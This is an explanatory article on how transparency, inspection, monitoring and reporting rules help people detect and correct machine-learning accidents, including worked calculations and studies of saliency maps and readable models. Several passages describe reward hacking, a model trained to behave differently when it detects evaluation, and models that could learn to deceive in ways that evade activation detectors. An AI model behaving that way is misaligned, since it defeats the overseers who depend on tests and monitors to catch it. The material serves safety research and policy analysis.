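# How transparency and policy affect the detection and correction of machine-learning accidents

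## What counts as an accident, and what transparency and policy mean here

A machine-learning accident is unintended harm caused by a system that learned its behaviour from data and did not do what its designers meant it to do. The system may be driver-assistance software in a car, a program that looks for tumours on a scan, a chatbot, or an AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser to do tasks with little supervision. Engineers try to prevent accidents by building better systems, and transparency and policy are two other ways to deal with them. Transparency, roughly, lets people find out what a system does and why. Policy is the set of rules on who must look for unsafe behaviour, who must report it and who must act. How much either one helps people notice and correct unsafe behaviour is an empirical question.

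### The 2016 definition

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems, a definition that later writers often cite. The paper also describes an accident more loosely, as a case where a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced "harmful and unexpected results". Neither definition includes deliberate misuse, which the paper lists separately as "abuse".

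The word "unexpected" is the weaker part of the definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) points out that companies testing self-driving cars on public roads expected those cars to fail. A company can foresee that some harm will happen without intending it, so "unintended" is the part worth keeping.

Amodei and colleagues use a fictional office-cleaning robot to introduce five technical problems that can cause accidents. Negative side effects arise when the objective covers only the task and ignores everything else, so the robot knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. Reward hacking means scoring well on the objective while defeating its purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its vision. Scalable oversight is a problem when the correct standard is impractical to apply often, such as asking everyone in the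 office whether they have lost anything each time the robot empties a bin. Safe exploration concerns trial and error, since the robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift concerns conditions unlike those in training, as when a robot cleans an office with the harsh materials it learned to use on a factory floor.

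The paper sorts these problems by where the design went wrong. In side effects and reward hacking, the designer wrote down the wrong objective. In scalable oversight, the designer has the right objective, or a way to evaluate it, but cannot evaluate it often enough. In exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, and the harm comes from poor training data or from a model too limited to learn the task.

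*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, separates mistakes from misalignment. In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will cause harm. In misalignment, it knowingly goes against the developer's intent, in a deliberately broad sense of "knowingly". Both count as accidents under the 2016 definition, and that wider category is more useful for studying detection because somebody has to find out what happened in either case. The distinction still affects how hard detection is, since a robot that covers a mess so that nobody will see it is harder to catch than one that overlooked the mess.

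An "incident" is an event in which a system caused harm or crossed a boundary that it should have kept, and which a company, investigator or regulator recorded. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* narrows "AI incident" to events that led to actual harm, and classes events that could plausibly lead to harm, including near misses, as "AI hazards". But its definition of an incident is also broader, because it covers harm from the use of AI as well as from its malfunction, and so includes misuse. Counts of incidents are therefore a poor measure of accidents. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports that incidents have surged with wider use of AI, and suggests that current prevention may be falling short. That may be right, but wider use would produce more incidents even if every system stayed as safe as before.

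### Where the 2016 paper put transparency and policy

Amodei and colleagues put transparency and policy outside the five problems, in a short list of related topics near the end of the paper that also includes privacy, fairness, security and abuse. On transparency, they ask how people can understand what complicated machine-learning systems are doing, and they cite work on visualising neural networks, some of it by Olah. On policy, they ask how to predict and respond to the "economic and social consequences" of machine learning, and the works they cite include two studies of how many jobs automation might threaten. They expected "fruitful intersection" between these topics and accidents but did not work out what it would consist of.

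The case for using policy to prevent accidents came mostly from later work. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) urged the US government to collect reports of accidents and near misses, pay for safety research, build up standards and testing, and cooperate with other countries. To get companies to share details, they suggested protecting commercial secrets in the reports, or making disclosure compulsory for certain kinds of incident. Their employer, the Georgetown research centre CSET, also gave transparency a more central place. One of the three categories in its overview of AI safety, "assurance", covers whether human operators can easily analyse and understand a system.

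In the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues made monitoring one of four core problems. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the 2016 paper. The four were warier about regulation, arguing that strong safety rules nearly always arrive after a catastrophe and that competition can push both companies and regulators to take shortcuts.

### Five steps from unsafe behaviour to correction

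Transparency and policy bear on every type of accident because someone has to notice what went wrong and correct it. A broken vase is easy to notice, but if a cleaning robot is scored on how little mess it sees, it can earn a perfect score by disabling its vision, and its owner looks at the score. An employee whose phone the robot threw away may never connect the loss with the robot. Amodei and colleagues warned that reward hacking can "often go undetected" inside a larger system, and that safety checks which themselves rely on machine learning may fail silently in unfamiliar conditions. One remedy they proposed was the trip wire, a weakness that designers deliberately leave in place and monitor, so that an alarm goes off if the system exploits it. They acknowledged that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire and avoid it.

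Five things have to happen before anyone corrects unsafe behaviour:

1. The system or its operator records a trace of what happened.
2. Someone looks at the trace.
3. That person recognises the behaviour as a problem.
4. They escalate it to a manager, a developer or a regulator.
5. Someone with the power or the duty to act stops the system, repairs it or limits its use.

For an AI agent, the trace is usually a transcript, the stored record of the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs in one run. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommends activity logs so that investigators can trace a harm to its source, including a particular user's choices. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a log for each part of an agent, since any part could be the cause. Such logs hold personal information and cost money to store, so operators have reasons to delete them. A log of actions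 may also leave out whose identity the agent was using. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that operators record the identity behind every use of a tool, because without it investigators cannot tell whether someone gave the agent too much access or the agent bypassed a restriction.

A complete record helps only if someone reads it. Arnold and Toner describe operators who come to trust a system that usually works, stop watching it closely, and hesitate to intervene even when they notice something odd. Raji and Dobbe, who argue that accidents arise from organisations as much as from software, found a case in which managers could review their operators' conduct but rarely did. Some systems also act within microseconds, so the harm is done before a person could intervene.

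Escalation depends on arrangements made in advance. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and lists what the designers of a reporting system must decide: who reports and to whom, which events count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. Reports change nothing if the office that receives them cannot order a repair and nobody else has to read them.

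Because every step has to succeed, small failure rates compound quickly. Suppose each of the five steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others. The chance that an unsafe behaviour ends in correction is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. That rate is invented, and real steps are not independent, since a manager who ignores reports soon discourages people from making them. The calculation is still a reason to doubt any remedy that improves only one step.

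### Inspection and disclosure

Writers on AI use "transparency" for two activities, inspection and disclosure. Inspection means examining a system's internal workings, written reasoning or logs, beyond the final output that an ordinary user sees. Disclosure means that a developer or operator tells users, regulators or the public about a system or an incident. A company can do either without the other. For example, it can inspect its cleaning robot thoroughly and tell nobody what it found.

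Developers of large AI models disclose information mainly through system cards, documents published with a model that describe its tests and known problems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, largely decide how much to include, except where a law now prescribes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build, safeguard and test most advanced models, and least about models that companies use only internally. It accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding information.

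In the context of accidents, an explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output, given to a person who has to decide what to do about it. It may come from inspecting the system, or the system may generate it on request, but either kind of explanation may be false.

### Why learned systems are hard to inspect

Inspection would be straightforward if a person had written down the rules a system follows. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a simplified aircraft autopilot that follows fixed rules: it raises the nose whenever the nose sinks, and it answers a tilt to one side with a slight roll to the other. After a mishap, an engineer can work out which condition set off which response. A very simple learned model is readable too. Their second example predicts a person's salary from age and schooling, which one can write as

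predicted salary = *a* × age + *b* × years of schooling

Training means finding the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the data. Anyone can read the result, because *a* is how much each additional year of age adds to the prediction.

A neural network also uses learned numbers, called weights, but it may have billions of them. The weights connect layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome to the next layer. During training, the network processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly so that the error would have been smaller. This is repeated over a very large number of examples. Developers first train language models this way on huge amounts of text, then train them further by rewarding good outputs, and reward hacking can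 occur during this further training.

Nobody writes a rule such as "phones are not rubbish". If the trained robot treats a phone differently from a sweet wrapper, the difference comes from the combined effect of many weights, so there is no line of code to look up.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. They change with each input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training. Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what these numbers represent and what the network computes with them. People often call neural networks "black boxes", but Rudner and Toner object to the term because researchers understand the mathematics and can print out every weight. But researchers cannot easily use those millions of numbers to explain, for example, why a model mistook a cat for a dog.

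Many current language models also produce a chain of thought, which is text that anyone can read and in which the model reasons before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and fluently defended that answer line by line. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean, but just before that it wrote that the pencil and the candle seemed to fit well. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer, and a reader cannot judge this from the text alone.

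Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access for outside auditors. With black-box access, auditors can only give the system inputs and see its outputs. They can stage messes for the cleaning robot and watch, but they cannot stage every possible mess, and if the robot stops in time they cannot tell whether the learned model or a separate safety filter stopped it. With white-box access they can also read the weights and activations and train the model further, for instance to bring out harmful abilities that it does not normally show. Grey-box access lies in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, so it is closer to disclosure, although the developer may share them with only one auditor. At the start of 2024, according to the paper,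 outside audits of the leading models had relied mainly on black-box access. Casper and colleagues argue for more access largely because of the techniques it makes possible. However, auditors who can read the weights and activations may still not understand them, and only experiments can show how many more flaws auditors find with more access.

Researchers have studied these questions in very different ways. Theory can give reasons to expect that inspection and rules reduce accidents, but it doesn't measure by how much. Experiments with volunteers measure whether an explanation helps people catch a model's errors, usually in small tasks with no stakes. Other researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it. They can score the auditors exactly because they know what the flaw is, though natural flaws may be harder to find. Frontier developers inspect their own models before release,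 which tests inspection on real systems, but nobody knows everything the inspectors missed. Accident investigators can follow a single case through all five steps, from the first trace to the repair, but they see only the cases that came to light. Legal scholars can compare a statute with past incidents to establish what a company would have had to report, but not whether it would have complied. Natural experiments, which compare places or periods with and without a disclosure rule, come closest to measuring how policy affects the amount of harm, provided that nothing else important changed at the same time.

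## Why inspection and rules might reduce accidents, in theory

Developers usually look for unsafe behaviour by giving a system many inputs, comparing the outputs with what they wanted and fixing what goes wrong. But two models that give the same outputs in every test can still differ on untested inputs. In theory, developers might be able to tell such models apart by inspecting their internals.

### Models that pass the same tests

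*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and *D*, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so cases grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*. Data from this period determine the growth rate, but not β or *D* separately.

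Suppose the growth rate is 0.25 a day. A model with β = 0.5 and *D* = 4 fits that exactly, and so does one with β = 0.3 and *D* = 20. Both will fit any further data from the same weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 15 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 53 per cent. Anyone who can read β and *D* can see that the models differ. To tell which is right, they also need evidence from outside the model of how long patients stay infectious.

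Neural networks have the same problem with far more numbers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights among other things. All the copies scored close to 75.9 per cent on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Ten copies of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. A clinic with that camera could not tell from the standard score whether its copy would work well on its images.

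They propose better testing, with a separate test for each thing the system must do. That would catch the camera problem without anyone inspecting the model's internals, but only if somebody thinks to test for it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this limit in general form as a theorem. Tests cover a finite set of situations. If two models behave identically in all of those but differently elsewhere, they produce the same test results with the same probabilities, so no scoring method can tell them apart.

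The proof is short because the assumptions contain most of the conclusion. The practical question is whether such pairs of models exist, and they are easiest to imagine where a model can detect signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to give the label "refuse" when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and "comply" when they mentioned deployment. It did so every time on new requests, so an evaluator who used only the first wording would have seen a model that always refuses. When the instructions were paraphrased, however, the model chose the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases. Because the model was deliberately trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that such models are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them.

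The same paper derives a bound that shows how far realistic testing can help:

*V* ≤ √(2 × *I*)

Here *V* is the largest possible difference between the probability of any behaviour in testing and its probability in real use. *I* measures how much the model's observations reveal about whether it is in testing or real use, from 0 for nothing to about 0.69 for certainty. If *I* is 0.005, *V* is at most 0.1. Making tests resemble real use therefore limits how differently a model can behave on average, but it does little about rare accidents. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 runs, a thousand perfectly realistic test runs have a 99% chance of missing it.

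Reading a model can reveal a flaw that the standard test would score as correct. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and assigned a lower risk to those who also had asthma. This matched the hospital records because doctors had treated patients with asthma more aggressively, and more records of the same kind would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive. A doctor who sees that the model associates asthma with lower risk can object before that happens.

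Nobody can read such a rule off a large neural network. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an early essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether a system that is readable with 200 rules stays readable with 100,000. Santos-Grueiro thinks internal evidence might distinguish between models that look the same in tests, but says it is an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects safe behaviour in general rather than only under test conditions.

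### Readable models and added explanations

Lipton mainly objects that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning. The word can mean that a person can work through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or only that mathematicians can prove something about the training procedure. A formula with two inputs, like the salary example, easily meets these standards. A formula with thousands of specially constructed inputs does not meet the first two, although it has the same mathematical form. Even a single weight can mislead, since the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and weak immunity.

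Explanations produced after the fact can be useful without describing how the model works, but they can also be plausible and false. Lipton compares them to the way people justified admissions decisions by citing an applicant's "leadership," which often disguised racial or gender discrimination. These problems don't refute the case for inspection, but a law that required "interpretable" systems without defining the term would let each company choose the definition that was easiest to meet.

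Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for replacing explanations with models simple enough to read. A common type of explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that this second model cannot always be right, because the original would then be unnecessary. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and the user does not know which ones. Even when it gives the same answer as the original, it may use different inputs.

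Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Experts designed it, so it is not a learned model. It requires more than 130 entries, but a learned list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about equally accurate on records from one Florida county. Complexity also creates data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a 130-entry form has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

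Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least making companies publish how accurate the readable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and expects that few black boxes would then qualify. The proposal is persuasive for credit scores and many medical risk scores, which use tables of data with meaningful columns. It offers much less for AI agents, because nobody has a readable model that can browse the web or write software at a comparable level. Those systems can only be inspected imperfectly or not at all.

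### When developers train against the check

Inspection can also lose its value because of how developers use it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put the idea in its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

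Developers often train language models to raise a score that stands in for human approval. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how, after a certain amount of this training, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. The charts that developers normally watch during training show no sign of this decline, which only a separate evaluation reveals.

A warning signal can fail in the same way. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studied a language model trained on legal tasks with a reward based on surface features of its answers. The researchers designed a diagnostic score to detect when the model overdid those features. Before training, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 across right and wrong answers. Afterwards, nearly every answer scored about 0.99, and almost all were wrong. The diagnostic had too much in common with the reward, and the paper concludes that a check must be structurally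 independent of whatever it monitors.

If developers penalise a pattern of activations that appears when a model deceives its user, the model may stop deceiving, or it may learn to deceive with a different pattern. A detector for the original pattern will show nothing in either case. Some safety researchers therefore want to keep interpretability out of training altogether, as an independent test. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, takes the opposite view. It proposes using them to see what a model would learn from each piece of data, then changing the training so that the model learns something better. The two positions are compatible if a developer trains with some tools and reserves others for checking, as long as the reserved tools measure something different. Researchers can measure whether chains of thought stay informative under this kind of pressure.

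### Two illustrative calculations

The earlier calculation used the same probability of success for all five steps from unsafe behaviour to correction. A more realistic calculation uses a separate probability for each step, conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Share of problems corrected if this step never failed |
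|---|---|---|
| Recording a trace | 0.9 | 18% |
| Looking at it | 0.5 | 32.4% |
| Recognising the problem | 0.8 | 20.25% |
| Escalating it | 0.5 | 32.4% |
| Acting on it | 0.9 | 18% |

With these figures, 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.162, so people correct 16.2 per cent of problems. If explanations were so good that nobody misjudged a trace, that would rise to 20.25 per cent. A rule that made someone look at every trace would double it to 32.4 per cent, even if nobody understood the traces any better.

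Whether inspection or rules would help more depends on which steps are weak. If reviewers recognise a well-hidden flaw only one time in ten, they correct about 2 per cent of problems, and perfect recognition would raise that to about 20 per cent. Inspection should therefore matter most for flaws that do not show in outputs, and rules for flaws that people would recognise if they looked.

Companies cannot read every transcript, so they may use an automated monitor to choose which ones people see. The second calculation shows how much work that leaves. Suppose agents complete a million runs, of which 10 contain a real incident. The monitor catches 90 per cent of incidents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless runs:

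- real incidents flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- harmless runs flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Reviewers receive about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. Checking them all at ten minutes each takes one person more than four working weeks. Someone who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next alert too, even if it is real, so a monitor that makes it easier to look for accidents can make reviewers worse at recognizing them.

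A second monitor with the same accuracy, applied only to the alerts, would leave about nine alerts, of which eight are real. This works only if the two monitors make mistakes independently, because monitors that react to the same superficial features will raise the same false alarms and miss the same incidents.

### The economic case for rules

Companies may look for and report flaws less than the public would want, because they know more about their systems than customers or regulators do and because other people bear part of the harm. Suppose a repair costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear only $1 million. The repair would leave society $8 million better off but the company $1 million worse off. The company also has a reason not to tell customers about the flaw, since they could buy something else. People who aren't customers, such as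 pedestrians near a self-driving car, can't protect themselves by switching products.

Rudin notes that a prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Raji and Dobbe give the example of Netflix, which exposed private viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. Subscribers could sue because US law protects such records unusually strongly, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would otherwise have been as willing to compromise.

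A company that inspects its own systems still has a conflict of interest. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) points out that the same developer may supply the information about a system, judge it and decide what to do. A duty to disclose involves someone outside the company, and may change conduct before anyone reads the disclosure. US lenders, for instance, must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. An officer at one lender said this makes developers ask whether they are comfortable telling the world which factors they use. Other analysts find that these explanations rarely help the people who receive them.

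Liability is another way to make companies pay for harm, but it can discourage reporting. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists fear that a report will be used against someone among the common reasons why people avoid reporting systems, along with unclear forms and a lack of follow-up. The size of the problem is easy to underestimate. Let *L* be what an incident will cost the company once it becomes known, *q* the chance that it becomes known even if the company hides it, and *F* the fine for hiding it. Reporting costs *L*, while hiding costs *q* × (*L* + *F*) on average. A company that cares only about money will report if

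*F* > *L* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

If *L* is $5 million and *q* is one in ten, the fine must exceed $45 million. Regulators can also raise *q* through audits and whistleblower protection, or lower *L* by limiting how others may use a report. Limits that are too broad would leave injured people without compensation and weaken the company's reason to make repairs. A company that must report only known incidents can also comply by not looking for any. The economic argument therefore supports requiring companies to look for incidents as well as report them.

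Rules can oblige manufacturers to look for faults by requiring evidence of safety in advance. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is safe enough before its broad use, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. US aviation is closer to this approach than the car industry is, because the aviation regulator generally becomes involved early in development. Regulators would still need reports of problems that testing missed.

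### Accidents outside the model

Inspecting a model will miss causes that lie outside it. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, argues that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. On her view, safety depends on how the parts, the people and the organisation interact. Dobbe applies Leveson's lessons to AI and criticises the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues for concentrating on technical components.

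Predictive policing is one of Dobbe's examples. Engineers may adjust a crime-prediction model until it passes a statistical test of fairness. If officers still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily, those arrests become data for the next version, and the bias returns. An auditor who examined only the first model's weights would find nothing wrong.

Raji and Dobbe reach a similar conclusion by comparing the 2016 categories with real cases. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an adviser built with IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. A new drug changed how lung cancer was treated, based on evidence from very few patients, but Watson's recommendations stayed the same. The project closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. Under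 the 2016 categories, this would be a problem of scalable oversight, but Raji and Dobbe suggest that the task may have been unsuitable for machine learning.

They also discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and give the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. According to Dobbe's later chapter, which is more exact, US investigators named the test driver's conduct as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. Leveson's lesson that "blame is the enemy of safety" applies to both descriptions, because replacing the driver or the managers would leave the next driver with the same dull task.

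Even under the system-safety view, somebody still has to find the faulty component. After the fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, investigators criticised a design that let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, and they found that the car could not identify a truck crossing its path. Dobbe accepts that the vision system needed either a redesign or limits on where drivers could use it. Either fix requires someone to know what the system fails to detect. Leveson's own account of control likewise requires that whoever controls a process be able to observe its state.

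### What transparency can cost

One objection to transparency is that people will game a system once they understand it. Lipton's example is credit scoring, where the US company FICO chose a readable type of model. Borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which makes them no better able to repay a loan. Rudin replies that a score people can game was badly designed, and that people could raise a good one only by becoming more creditworthy. That is reasonable for credit, but a safety monitor has to rely on imperfect signs of trouble. Publishing exactly what triggers it would help a dishonest operator avoid triggering it. A regulator could receive those details without the public seeing them.

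Confidential access also reduces the second drawback, the loss of trade secrets, although the public must then trust whoever has the access. In some cases, Rudin would pay the creator of a readable model a lump sum so that everyone could use it. Some secrecy protects very little of technical interest. Rudin says, for example, that COMPAS's documentation indicates that people could understand the score if its owner published it. Rudin also concedes that too broad a ban on black boxes could drive companies away from useful work.

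False reassurance is harder to limit. Rudin shows two heat maps of the parts of a photograph that an image classifier relied on. One explains why the picture might show a husky and the other why it might show a flute, yet they look almost the same. Someone who saw only the husky map could easily conclude that the classifier recognised the dog for good reasons. If explanations like that lowered the chance of recognising a problem from 0.8 to 0.6 in the first calculation, people would probably feel more confident, but they would correct 12 per cent of problems instead of 16.

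## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes

The best-known case of people catching a dangerous flaw by reading a model is the source of Lipton's asthma example. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, the networks scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

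The project nevertheless decided against using the networks on patients, because a less accurate model, made up of written rules, had learned from the same data the link between asthma and lower risk that Lipton describes. According to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers took this rule to their next project meeting. The doctors there considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care.

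The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have removed asthma from the data, but they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective and recommended sending them home.

### Editing out the flaw

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It scored 0.857, slightly better than the less readable methods they compared it with. The model adds up 56 terms, most of which depend on a single fact about the patient, such as age or temperature. Anyone can look at a graph of each term to see how it changes the risk. The total converts to a probability of death:

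probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

An average patient starts with log-odds of about −2.2, a risk of 10 per cent. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term is zero, the total is −0.85 and the risk is 30 per cent. If the patient also has asthma, and the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented figure), the predicted risk falls to 24 per cent. A doctor can set the asthma term to zero, which restores the 30 per cent, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training data, so removing one doesn't shift the average prediction. The right value for asthma has to come from medical knowledge, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

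The researchers knew about the asthma problem before they trained this model, so finding it again was not a hard test. But they also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, two patterns the original project had missed. They suspected the same cause and recommended further investigation.

A larger model was harder to read. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that contributed most to that patient's risk. A harmful term that mattered only for other patients would not have appeared.

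### Saliency maps and feature attribution

A neural network has no separate terms to read, so researchers use feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For images, they usually display the result as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest version uses gradients. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the network's score for "husky" by 0.02, the gradient for that pixel is 2. The software calculates this for every pixel and colours the largest values most brightly. A variant called guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers.

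Another method, LIME, makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words from a review, and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum to those results and presents each word's weight as its importance.

SHAP, which is also common, borrows a way of dividing credit from game theory. Suppose a network predicts these risks of death for a patient:

| Information given to the network | Predicted risk |
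|---|---|
| Neither age nor fever | 10% |
| Age only | 14% |
| Fever only | 12% |
| Both | 30% |

Adding age first raises the risk by 4 percentage points, while adding it after fever raises it by 18. SHAP averages the two and assigns age 11 points. Fever gets the average of 2 and 16, which is 9. Together they account for the full rise of 20 points. But a doctor who sees only "age 11, fever 9" can't tell that most of the rise comes from the combination, since age alone adds 4 points and fever alone adds 2.

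### Maps that survive the destruction of the model

An explanation can only help someone find a flaw in a model if it depends on what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps meet this condition. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so its saliency maps should change completely.

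Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised the network, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same however much of it they randomised. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the map's numerical values had changed a great deal. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures. People find such maps convincing because the maps trace the object in the photograph, but the maps would do that whether or not the network worked.

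*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, showed that the result of the original test depends on the task. Its experiments used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object when applied to a trained network and produced a visibly different map for a random one. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that the method is useless for every task. Researchers still use the test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but a map that passes may not help the person looking at it.

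### Looking for a flaw without knowing what it is

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, gave people models with known flaws. They had trained the models on pictures containing an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of young children's hands. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue changed its answer to the label associated with that cue more than 85 per cent of the time.

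Two hundred volunteers rated how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible irrelevant cues. Some participants saw saliency maps. Others saw the training examples that had most influenced the model, or a concept test, which measures how strongly the output depends on an idea chosen in advance, such as "stripes". The table gives the median ratings for flawed models.

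| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people who had no warning more doubtful, but only enough to move them to the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and a concept test rejected the flawed model. Even that result depends on someone guessing which cue to test for, because a concept test for stripes does not reveal that the model relies on a tag.

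The maps also raised false alarms, tending to highlight a tag the researchers had added to an image even when the model did not rely on it. None of the methods reliably revealed a model that relied on a blurred background. But *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may expose unknown cues, and proposes a common measure for comparing different types of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues' results still suggest that explanations are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for prompting one.

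### Readable formulas and large errors

The asthma case suggests that people will do better with a model they can read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula. The simplest version added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot.

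The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula valued the bathrooms at $1.05 million, more than it valued the entire floor area, so its prediction was far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The published test statistics imply a difference of about a fifth to just over a third of a standard deviation. This effect is modest, and it is the opposite of what advocates of readable models would hope for.

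Participants who saw the formula, which was based on bathrooms and floor area, were the best at predicting the model's output, so they had understood it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model's, the formula made no difference to how well they corrected the error. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual layout improved everyone's estimates, and participants who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse. Both remedies take little effort, and neither requires explaining the model.

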